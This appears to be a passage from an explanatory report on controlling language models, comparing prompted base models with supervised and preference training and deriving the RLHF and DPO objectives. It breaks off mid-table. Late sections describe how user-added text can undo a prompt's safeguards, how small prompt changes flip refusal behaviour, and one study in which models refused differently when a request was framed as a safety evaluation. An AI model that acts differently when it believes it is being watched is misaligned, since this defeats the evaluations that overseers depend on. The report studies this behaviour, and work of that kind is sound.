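# Controlling language models: preference training compared with pretraining alone

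## The two kinds of training and what it means to control a model

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is, and it writes by picking continuations one after another. Developers train it in two phases. During *pretraining*, they train the network to predict the next piece of a very large body of text, without labels marking which text is good. *Post-training* is all later training, which uses example answers, judgements that one output is better than another, and tasks whose answers a program can check. ChatGPT and Claude have gone through both phases. A researcher can also stop after pretraining and use the resulting *base model*, steering it only through the prompt.

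Prompting doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and relies on behaviour the model has already learned through prediction. *Preference training*, the part of post-training that uses judgements of better and worse, changes the weights. How much control each method gives depends on what the training behind it optimises.

### Tokens and the next-token loss

The pieces of text are called tokens. Most are whole words, and the rest are word fragments or single characters. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Lambert's *Lecture 1*, from a course on post-training, puts the usual amount of pretraining text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, which laboratories filter from a collection 10 to 20 times larger.

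For a text made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, pretraining minimises the next-token loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to the token that came next in the text, given the tokens before it. Barolo's example is a text that begins "The study found that". A model might give 8% to "participants" and 3% to "students". If the next word is "participants", that position adds −ln 0.08, or about 2.5, to the loss; if it is "students", it adds about 3.5. Training adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the total loss, then repeats this on other text. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer at each position is the token that comes next.

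To generate text, the same network computes a probability for each possible next token. A sampling program uses these probabilities to pick a token and appends it to the text. This repeats until the program picks an end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

The formula does not refer to a user, a question or an answer. On the web, the question "What is the capital of France?" often appears in a quiz, followed by the same question about Germany and then Spain. A base model given this prompt can therefore continue with more quiz questions, and this is a good output as measured by its loss. Aalto University's course page *Instruction Tuning and RLHF* describes this behaviour in early models. The textbook chapter *Post-training* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) reprints two cases from early work with OpenAI's GPT models. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced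 a similar request about gravity. Asked to translate "The small dog" into French, it completed the English sentence with the dog crossing the road.

Even a very large base model can keep writing after it has given the answer. Lambert gives Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops. Both models produced the correct name, so a difference in knowledge doesn't explain the difference in their responses.

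### The order of the stages

Developers usually train models in the order below. The amounts are Lambert's round figures for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, and for Tülu 3, an open model from 2024.

| Stage | Data | What training does | Rough amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, books, code, papers | Lowers the next-token loss on all of it | 5–50 trillion tokens or more |
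| Midtraining | Chosen text, in the planned last part of pretraining | Lowers the same loss | Varies by developer |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Requests paired with good answers | Lowers the same loss on the answers | InstructGPT 10,000 examples; Tülu 3 1 million |
| Preference training | Several outputs for one prompt, with a judgement of which is better | Makes outputs like the preferred ones more probable | InstructGPT 100,000 comparisons; Tülu 3 1 million |
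| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Problems, such as mathematics, whose answers a program can check | Makes outputs that pass the check more probable | Tülu 3 10,000 prompts |

Midtraining is the least settled term in the table. SFU NatLangLab's *Post-training* (2026), a set of university slides, treats it as a stage within pretraining, and a midtrained model still counts as a base model. The order of the stages isn't fixed either, and some developers skip or repeat stages.

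SFT changes the data but keeps the pretraining objective. Jurafsky and Martin explain that the developer treats the requests and answers as additional training text and continues training the model to predict the next token. Lambert writes the loss as the same sum of log probabilities, now taken over the answer's tokens and conditioned on the request.

Preference training also changes the objective. In one pair that Jurafsky and Martin adapt from a public dataset, the prompt is a question about what malaria is. The preferred reply quotes a health agency's definition, and the rejected reply is a claim not to know. The judgement applies to the whole reply and, unlike a good answer alone, includes an example of what to avoid. It is also easier to give, since a person can recognise the better of two answers without being able to write either.

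### The claim that pretraining makes control hard

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains on preferred and rejected outputs without a separate model to score them. The paper opens with the claim that precise control of language models' behaviour is "difficult due to the completely unsupervised nature of their training".

Their reason is that people with very different goals and levels of skill wrote the text, and the next-token loss does not distinguish between them. A coding assistant needs to have seen common programming mistakes to correct them, but the code it writes should resemble the good code that may be rare in its training data. Similarly, if half of all people believe a misconception, a model should contain that information but should not assert the misconception in half of its answers.

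The pretraining loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text, so better pretraining on the same text would bring the model closer to asserting the misconception half the time. But those frequencies depend on the preceding text, and the misconception will be much rarer than one in two among passages that open like a careful encyclopaedia entry. The argument therefore shows that a base model has no built-in leaning towards the good part of its data, but it leaves open how far a well-chosen prompt can supply one, and much depends on what "precise" means.

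Rafailov and colleagues mainly compare methods of preference training with one another, so their experiments were not designed to test the claim in their opening sentence. The models have up to 6 billion parameters, which is small by present standards. The baselines do include prompted base models: GPT-J with a bare instruction for summaries, and Pythia-2.8B with two worked examples in the prompt for dialogue. The dialogue results complicate the claim, because a weak run of preference training can evidently do worse than a base model prompted with two good examples. The researchers could find no prompt or sampling setting at which a publicly available dialogue model, trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, beat the base Pythia model. Their own DPO-trained model did at least as well as the prompted one.

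### Four parts of control

In this report, controlling a model means getting it to do the intended task, in the intended manner, reliably, and on prompts its developers did not foresee. A model can meet some of these four conditions without meeting the others, and researchers can measure each one separately.

The most basic kind of control is *getting the task done*. If the request is to translate "The small dog" into French, the model should produce a French phrase with the right meaning. The early GPT model failed to do this, though not necessarily because its French was poor.

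*Manner and format* means how the model does the task, including the length of the answer, its tone, and whether a note on grammar comes with the translation. A task can often be done correctly in many ways, so there is often no single right answer to score against. According to Aalto University, people's comparisons can teach a model things that example answers capture less well, such as when to be brief and when to elaborate.

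*Ruling outputs out* means ensuring that insults, dangerous instructions, invented medical advice and the like almost never appear, which includes declining some requests. Average quality is a poor guide to this part because rare failures matter more than they do in a task like translation, where a model that does well 99 times in 100 is good. A model that abuses the user once in 100 conversations will do so 10,000 times in a million. A prompt can make good outputs much more likely and still leave bad ones too likely. Jurafsky and Martin cite work by Gehman and colleagues in which entirely harmless prompts led language models to produce hate speech. Refusing harmless requests is also an error. Lambert gives the example of a model that refuses to explain how to kill a Linux process, a routine computing task.

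*Holding up across prompts* means that the other three still hold when the wording or subject changes. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) had specialists in Islamic ethics probe several models, and rewording the same issue could substantially change the models' reasoning. Testing across subjects requires tasks that differ from those used in training. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a well-known collection of 1,600 instruction datasets contains 25 on textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Training on 24 of those and testing on the last would show little about new tasks, so researchers sort the datasets into clusters of similar tasks, 76 in this collection, and hold back a whole cluster for testing.

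### Two confounds

Many published studies compare a base model with the finished assistant made from it. This comparison has two faults as a test of preference training.

Several stages separate a finished assistant from its base model. University of Washington slides from 2026 show SFT, more than one form of reinforcement learning, and the merging of separately trained models between the two. Comparing Llama 3.1 405B with Tülu 3 405B also spans several stages, so it shows the effect of post-training as a whole, and any share of that effect assigned to preference training is a guess.

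Sencar and colleagues separated the effects of the two stages in an experiment. They trained one version of a model with about 2,800 extra SFT examples written or edited by their specialists, and another with the same examples plus about 5,400 preference pairs. Specialists then compared answers to 150 new prompts without being told which model had written which. They preferred the SFT version in 51.3% of judgements and the baseline in 14.4%. They preferred the version with preference data to the SFT version by a much smaller margin, 28.0% to 20.9%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.166). Someone who compared only the baseline with the final model would have seen a large gain and might well have attributed it to the preference data. This is one study on one narrow subject, and the preference data was added after SFT had already fixed many of the faults, so I would not treat the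 result as a general ranking of the two methods.

The same caution applies to preventing certain outputs, which people often associate with preference training. Jurafsky and Martin report that Bianchi and colleagues substantially reduced harmful answers by mixing 500 safety examples into a large SFT dataset.

The other problem is with the base model. Lambert notes that base models are becoming more flexible through midtraining and better mixtures of data. Those mixtures can include questions with answers and worked instructions, the same form of text that SFT uses. If a recent base model answers a plain question, its developers may have trained it to do so during what they call pretraining. Outsiders can seldom check. According to Barolo, companies that sell access to their models usually keep the detailed composition of the data private, releasing a model's weights does not mean releasing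 its data, and only a few projects, such as OLMo 2, publish everything. In Lambert's example, the base Llama 3.1 405B still kept writing past the answer, whatever instruction-like text its pretraining included.

These faults bias the comparison in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel. Mixing supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with preference training tends to overstate what preference training adds. Instruction-like text in the base model's training data makes pretraining alone look more capable than it would if the model had learned only to predict ordinary web text. The cleanest test would take a base model with published training data, give it a good prompt, and compare it with a version that has had SFT and a version that has had both SFT and preference training.

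### How researchers score the outputs

Researchers score outputs with a handful of measures, some computed by a program and some resting on human judgement:

- BLEU scores a translation by how many of its short word sequences also occur in a human reference translation, with a penalty for translations that are too short.
- COMET and MetricX are neural networks trained on human ratings to predict the quality of a translation; a higher COMET score is better, and a lower MetricX score is better because it estimates errors.
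- MQM, short for Multidimensional Quality Metrics, has professional translators mark each error by type and severity, and adds up the weighted errors.
- ROUGE scores a summary by the words and word sequences that it shares with a reference summary.
- Human win rate is the share of comparisons in which people prefer one system's output to another's, or to a reference.

Word overlap takes little compute to measure, but it is easy to game and gives low scores to good summaries that use different words from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues warn that ROUGE, a word-overlap metric, can correlate poorly with what people prefer. They used win rates instead, mostly with GPT-4 in place of human judges. In one comparison from a check on summaries, GPT-4 agreed with people 67% of the time, while people agreed with each other 65% of the time.

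The wording of the judge's instructions still mattered. In that comparison, people preferred the DPO model's summaries to a rival's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 47% of the time when asked only which summary better covered the important points, and 54% when also asked to consider concision, so the wording changed which system won. With the simpler instruction, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. Length is also a problem when comparing base and post-trained models. Cheng, Tian and Xu note in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) that post-training tends to lengthen outputs and that human raters often score longer answers higher. A post-trained model can therefore raise its win rate partly by writing more.

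## Steering a pretrained model with prompts alone

A base model's probabilities for the next token depend on all the text before it, so the person writing the prompt can make the model much more likely to follow a question with an answer than with, say, another quiz question. The usual method is to write the beginning of a document that would naturally continue with the desired output.

Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, used prompts alone to get facts out of the base version of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model. To find the area of Vygozero, a Russian lake, they gave the areas of other lakes in sentences such as "The total area of Lake Victoria is 68800 square kilometres" and ended the prompt with "The total area of Vygozero is". The prompt contained no question or instruction, but a document that begins this way almost always continues with a number.

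The layout can also determine whose words the model writes. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes prompts laid out like a Reddit thread, with a title, an opening post and some comments. They end with the username of the person whose next comment the researchers want. Another of its prompts imitates an assistant chat log and ends with "User:", so the base model writes the human's next message. Putting "TL;DR" after an article to get a summary works the same way.

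*Few-shot prompting* means putting worked examples of a task in the prompt. OpenAI made the method well known in 2020 with GPT-3, which it tested on translation and other tasks.

### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed an account of why examples work. Pretraining documents are coherent over long stretches: a page of French exercises usually remains a page of French exercises. To predict such text well, a model has to use the early part of a document to infer what kind of document it is. Examples in a prompt share a hidden property, such as "each English phrase has its French translation after it", and the model can infer that property in the same way. In symbols,

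$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(y \mid x, c)\, p(c \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a continuation and $c$ is a kind of document. Adding examples changes $p(c \mid x)$, the probability of each kind of document given the prompt.

As an invented example, suppose that the probability of "translations follow" starts at 2%, and that each example pair is ten times as likely in a document of that kind as in any other. By Bayes' rule, each example then multiplies the odds of "translations follow" (the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false) by ten.

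| Example pairs in the prompt | Odds of "translations follow" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 17% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 67% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% |

A fourth example would raise the probability to 99.5%, a much smaller gain than the second or third gave. Less distinctive examples would raise it more slowly. If each pair were only twice as likely in a translation document, it would take ten of them to reach 95%. If the starting probability were zero, no number of examples would help. In this account, the examples make a translation more likely to come next but don't improve the model's French. The quality of the translation depends on what the model learned in pretraining.

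Xie and colleagues tested their theory on small networks and synthetic text, and *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to large models. The arithmetic above is a simplification. It gives the same answer for any order of the examples, but Xie and colleagues found that order mattered, and that a prompt with no examples sometimes did better than one with a few. Researchers also disagree about what happens inside the network. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, 2025) cites proposals that the model does something like gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts weights in training) while it reads the examples, as well as evidence against this.

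If prompting mostly selects among patterns the model already knows, it should do badly at teaching new ones. *The Missing Alignment Link of In-context Learning on Sequences*, a 2025 conference paper, tested this with an artificial pair of formal languages. Models did not consistently learn from examples how to translate sequences from one language into the other, except when the inputs were very short.

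### How much a fixed prompt can do

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, asked whether a prompt could turn a base model into a general assistant, which is a broader task than translating a phrase. They first measured how much post-training had changed the model's choice of tokens.

"The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs" tests how often a base model would choose the same tokens as its instruction-tuned version. The tuned model first answers a request, always choosing its most probable token. At each position in that answer, the base model is given the request and the answer so far, and the tuned model's token is looked up in the base model's ranking. With Llama-2-7B and its chat version, over 1,000 requests, 77.7% of the tuned model's tokens were the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. The paper counts the remaining 7.8% as shifted.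 In three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, the shifted share was between 5% and 8%.

Most of the shifted tokens concerned style or safety. They included greetings such as "Hello", connectives such as "However", the "Remember" that opens a closing reminder, and refusal words such as "sorry" and "cannot". Words that carried facts were mostly unshifted. The two models also differed more at the start of an answer than later.

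The small share of shifted tokens makes the two models look more alike than their outputs would be. At every position, the base model was continuing text that the tuned model had written. On its own, it might have started with another question and never answered. A few tokens can also determine the rest of a response. In an answer of 300 tokens, 7.8% is about 23 tokens, and one of them may be the "cannot" that makes it a refusal. The comparison also doesn't isolate preference training, because Llama-2's chat version had both SFT and preference training, while the tuned models in the other two pairs had only SFT.

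If a base model needs help mainly with style and with the opening of its answers, a prompt might supply both. Lin and colleagues wrote a 1,011-token prompt called URIAL and used it unchanged for every request. It begins with general rules to be helpful and honest, produce nothing harmful, and decline some controversial topics. Three example requests with answers follow, about types of renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession lawfully, and the best way to torture a friend who stole some money. The last answer is a refusal that suggests other ways to deal with the theft. The answers are written in a chatbot's style, with a greeting, often a numbered list, and a friendly ending.

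For ordinary requests, GPT-4 scored the outputs from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. ChatGPT scored safety on a separate set of 200 malicious requests. The table gives the average of the six scores.

| Model | Base, request in a simple template | Base with URIAL | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (SFT and preference training) |
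| Mistral-7B | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (SFT and preference training) |

On the two stronger base models, the prompt did slightly better than the official post-training. Much of this came from the style of the examples. Llama-2-7B averaged only 3.18 with plainly written examples, and 3.72 when a search program picked the examples most similar to each request. Lin and colleagues modelled the examples' style on ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the judges were also OpenAI models, so some of the gain may come from the judges giving higher scores to text that resembles their own. However, human comparisons agreed with the automatic ones 87.8% of the time.

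Lin and colleagues didn't recommend replacing post-training everywhere, and said coding, mathematics and agents may still need it. But 1,011 tokens is very little text for an effect of this size. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) count such prompts among the short programs that can adapt a pretrained model to a task.

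### The gap on newer models

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tried URIAL on more base models and on a more established benchmark, MT-Bench. Each MT-Bench conversation has a request and a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores each answer out of 10.

| Base model | First answer: URIAL | First answer: tuned version | Follow-up: URIAL | Follow-up: tuned version |
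|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

On the first answer, URIAL beat the tuned version only with Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Llama-2-70B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. Averaged over both answers, GPT-4's base model scored 6.50 with URIAL, while the finished GPT-4 scored 8.99. For Llama-3-70B, the averages were 6.40 and 8.74. From Llama 2 to Llama 3, the 70B base model's first-answer score with URIAL barely improved, while the tuned version's rose from 7.37 to 8.96. The tuned versions had gone through several stages of post-training, so these gaps reflect the combined effect of those stages.

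Sampling settings had a large effect too. Lin and colleagues had always taken the most probable token, and their code included a repetition penalty. With those settings and no examples, the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. Some of the prompt's apparent success therefore came from how the program picked tokens. The tuned model did about equally well across the settings.

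Zhao and colleagues added more examples from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 high-quality requests and answers. First-answer scores rose over the first 10 to 30 examples and then levelled off, although Llama-3.1-8B has room for more than 200. Choosing examples carefully worked better than adding more. When the researchers tried 100 candidates as a fourth example and kept one of the best, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 6.95 to 7.61, and two more examples chosen this way raised it to 7.81. The tuned version scored 8.27. The researchers chose the examples by their effect on MT-Bench itself, which somewhat inflates the prompted model's scores.

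The Bayesian account predicts this levelling off, since further examples add little once the model has identified the kind of document. It doesn't explain the results Zhao and colleagues cite from other work, in which large numbers of examples kept improving translation, summarisation and classification.

The same study found that the answers in the examples matter more than the requests. Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.94 with URIAL's three answers alone and 6.99 with the requests included. It scored lower with the requests alone than with neither. Similarly, *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained only on answers could respond to a wide range of instructions, and that the same holds when the answers are given as examples in a prompt. These models seem to have already learned how requests relate to answers during pretraining, so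 the examples mainly need to show what a good answer looks like. Still, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell to 2.13 when Zhao and colleagues matched six answers with the wrong requests.

To compare prompting with training, they also used the same SkillMix examples for SFT, with no preference training. On Mistral-7B-v0.2, the two methods gave almost the same first-answer scores up to 50 examples, after which SFT kept improving. On Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and SFT needed 2,000 to 4,000 to match the best prompt. But SFT was better on follow-ups for both models, even though its training examples contained none, and on Mistral it came close to the official tuned version's follow-up score. SFT can thus close part of the gap between a prompted base model and a finished assistant without preference data.

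### Instruction tuning and the limits of pretraining

SFT can also change which tasks a model is able to do. In January 2025, Bigoulaeva and colleagues published a study of whether instruction tuning gives a model abilities that its base version lacks. They used SFT alone to tune 90 models from Llama-2 7B, Llama-2 13B and Mistral 7B, each with one pass over 20,000 examples drawn from 37 datasets. They then tested the tuned models on 21 tasks without examples in the prompt, and the base models on the same tasks both with and without examples.

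Across tasks, the tuned models' scores correlated significantly with those of the prompted base models. The scores themselves were often far apart. These are some of the results for Llama-2 13B, with the tuned scores averaged over three training runs:

| Task | In the tuning data? | Base, no examples | Base, with examples | Tuned, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | Yes | 34 | 37 | 81 |
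| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | Yes | 42 | 65 | 82 |
| StoryCloze (choosing the ending of a story) | No, but related tasks were | 51 | 82 | 82 |
| SocialIQA (questions about social situations) | No | 37 | 64 | 61 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | No | 1 | 58 | 51 |
| Tracking seven objects as people swap them | No | 15 | 14 | 13 |

Tuning helped greatly on tasks like SNLI that were in the tuning data. On all six tasks unrelated to that data, the prompted base model did slightly better than the tuned one. On GSM8K, a few examples in the prompt raised the base model's score from almost zero to 58%, so it could already do much of the mathematics but needed the examples to do so. On object tracking, where guessing would score about 14%, neither tuning nor prompting worked.

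Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that pretraining data limits what instruction-tuned models can do, just as it limits base models, with some added influence from the tuning data. Their experiments support only the narrower conclusion that a short run of SFT on other tasks did not create abilities beyond those few-shot prompting could already bring out. Any two capable models will tend to do well on the same tasks and badly on the same tasks, so a correlation between their scores cannot establish a limit. The study also did not test preference training, reinforcement learning or longer training runs. The SNLI scores show that training can add a good deal to what a few examples in a prompt bring out.

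### Tests on recent base models

Recent base models can respond to much shorter prompts than URIAL. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first two tokens of the model's answer and let it continue. For Olmo-3-7B, whose training data is public, the first token was a full stop with two line breaks and the second was "Okay". These tokens raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, from 42% to 78%. A version of the model trained by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks scored 75%. For Qwen3-14B, the opening "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%.

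Starting the answer with "Okay" worked because of what followed the word in training, not because the word explains how to solve a problem. In Olmo's midtraining data, 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces (step-by-step solutions written by other models) begin with "Okay". To test whether this was the cause, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller midtraining dataset and retrained the model from an earlier checkpoint. The model trained on the original data had an accuracy of 2.4% when its answers were made to begin with "Chicken", and on one problem it invented a question about chicken nuggets. The model trained on the edited data reached 37.2% with the same opening. In a separate run, they replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose", and the instruction "Think duck duck goose" then worked about as well as "Think step by step". This is strong evidence for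 the conditioning account, because changing what the words accompanied in training changed the effect of the prompt.

It also shows how much a modern base model's performance depends on midtraining. Olmo was trained on many worked solutions before post-training, so a model trained only on ordinary web text would not reach its 78%. The researchers found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B. Position also mattered, since inserting "Okay" at the start of the third or a later paragraph of an answer made Olmo less accurate than adding nothing.

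### What prompts control well and badly

Prompts are good at setting the task and the format. The jump on GSM8K is one example. In another, the base Gemma model scored 0.684 in a factual-recall competition when Khalil and Mourad prompted it with unfinished sentences, while the instruction-tuned version, used through its chat format, scored 0.568. They also got the base model to give no answer where none exists, such as the place of death of a living person, by writing "none" in about a third of the examples for questions of this kind. However, some of the control came from ordinary software, which cut off each output at the first line break, collected 64 to 256 outputs per question, and kept the answers that recurred.

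Examples are much less suited to ruling out outputs, and the Bayesian account suggests why. Suppose an assistant never abuses the user in one kind of document, and does so once in 100 answers in another. Three polite answers are certain in the first and 97% likely in the second, so they barely distinguish the two. Even 100 polite answers favour the first by a factor of only 2.7. A written rule ought to be more direct, but when Zhao and colleagues removed URIAL's rules and kept its examples, its MT-Bench scores didn't clearly change. This is indirect evidence, since MT-Bench measures the general quality of answers, not whether a model obeys prohibitions.

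In conversations, the weakness appears as early as the second answer on MT-Bench. Lin and colleagues had used a case study to support their claim that URIAL can handle several turns. Part of the problem is that all of URIAL's examples end after one answer. Adding a follow-up to each raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-answer score from 5.31 to 6.44. Keeping the three original examples unchanged and adding three separately labelled two-turn examples from SkillMix raised it to 6.71 instead, still a point below the tuned version's 7.73. These tests stop after two turns, so they don't directly measure how a prompted base model performs over a long conversation.

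URIAL did better against hostile users than one might expect. On the 200 malicious requests, Llama-2-7B's safety score rose from 1.57 with a simple template to 4.29 with URIAL and 4.97 with an eight-example version, nearly equal to the chat model's 5.00. Including an example of a refusal evidently helps a lot. But an average score can hide rare failures, and the people who wrote those requests were not trying to defeat this particular prompt. A user's message comes after the developer's examples in the same document. In the worked example, a user who added three pieces of text, each ten times more likely in some other kind of document, would lower the probability of "translations follow" from 95% back to 2%.

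Changing the prompt alone can alter how often the base model of Olmo-3-7B refuses requests. Wang and colleagues found that different short openings could make it refuse nearly everything, refuse selectively or comply, and that small changes in punctuation and spacing could turn selective refusal into compliance. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a small pilot study, compared the base model with its post-trained version on the same prompts. Presenting a request as part of a safety evaluation rather than ordinary use lowered the base model's refusal rate by about 11 percentage points. Depending on the framing, the post-trained version refused 19 to 34 points more often than the base model and complied harmfully 13 to 23 points less often. Its post-training combined SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, so it is unknown how much of these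 differences came from preference training.

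## How preference training changes a model's outputs

Preference training makes a model more likely to write the kind of output that people preferred, even without examples in the prompt. In the original method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect judgements of outputs, train a reward model to predict those judgements, and then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, while keeping it close to its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) combines the last two steps.

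Preference training normally starts from a model that has already had SFT, so the formulas below describe only part of the difference between a base model and an assistant.

### Collecting the judgements

For each prompt, developers sample two or more outputs and ask a person, or another language model, which is better. Raters often answer on a five- or eight-point scale for how much better one output is. Lambert's *Preference Data* reports that developers commonly keep only which output won, so a narrow win counts as much as a clear one.

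The preferred output only has to be better than the other one. If both answers to a mathematics question are wrong, the rater can pick the one with the smaller error, and Lambert notes that models can learn from such pairs. Developers can also create some pairs without a rater. For example, to teach a model to follow a request for a poem in which every sentence starts with "g", a developer can generate one poem with that condition in the prompt and one without it, then label the first as preferred.

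Developers also try to collect judgements on outputs from a recent version of the model they are training, because models differ in how they write. They therefore have to repeat the collection as the model changes. Meta collected judgements in 14 stages for Llama 2. Lambert puts the cost of a small six-week contract for human judgements at about $500,000.

### From judgements to rewards

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, converts wins and losses into scores. It assumes that each output $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, a single number, and that the probability of a rater preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

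$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs, A, B and C, with rewards 0, 1 and 2. Raters would prefer C to B 73% of the time and C to A 88% of the time. These predictions depend only on the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to all three rewards would not change them.

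Nobody observes the rewards directly, so developers train a reward model to estimate them. It is often a copy of the SFT model with an added layer that outputs one number. If $y_w$ is the winner of a comparison and $y_l$ the loser, training minimises the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's weights. Scoring the winner one point above the loser gives a loss of 0.31, and scoring it one point below gives 1.31. The trained reward model can then score outputs that no person has judged.

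### Reward minus a penalty

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that training a language model for reward alone has an undesirable optimum. If one output has the highest reward, the best policy is to write that output every time. A more accurate reward model would not prevent this, because the objective does not reward variety. The paper cites earlier work on translation, summarisation, stories and code in which training for reward made text less fluent or more repetitive.

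RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training writes $y$ in response to $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy of the starting model. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over outputs sampled from $\pi$. The KL divergence is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. The positive number $\beta$ sets how much reward the model must gain to offset a given amount of divergence.

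Suppose the starting model writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and $\beta$ is 1. Its average reward is 0.4 and its penalty is zero, for a total of 0.4. A model that always wrote C, the answer with the highest reward, would earn a reward of 2, but its penalty would be log(1/0.1), or 2.3. Its total would be −0.3, so at this value of $\beta$ it would score worse than the starting model.

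Developers usually optimise this objective with reinforcement learning, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The model generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make outputs more likely if their scores are high after subtracting the penalty.

### The optimum

The best possible $\pi$ has an exact formula, which Rafailov and colleagues derive in a few steps. First, put both terms inside one average:

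$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \right]$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum, and writing $r/\beta$ as $\log e^{r/\beta}$ allows the terms to combine:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}} \right]$$

The denominator isn't a probability distribution, because its values don't add up to 1 over all outputs. Dividing it by its total fixes this:

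$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimise is then $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions are equal, so the solution is $\pi = \pi^*$. Each output's new probability is its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

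In the example with $\beta = 1$, the products are 0.7 × 1 = 0.70 for A, 0.2 × 2.72 = 0.54 for B and 0.1 × 7.39 = 0.74 for C. They add up to 1.98, and dividing each product by this total gives the new probabilities.

| Output | Reward | Starting probability | After training, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.00000001 |
| B | 1 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.00009 |
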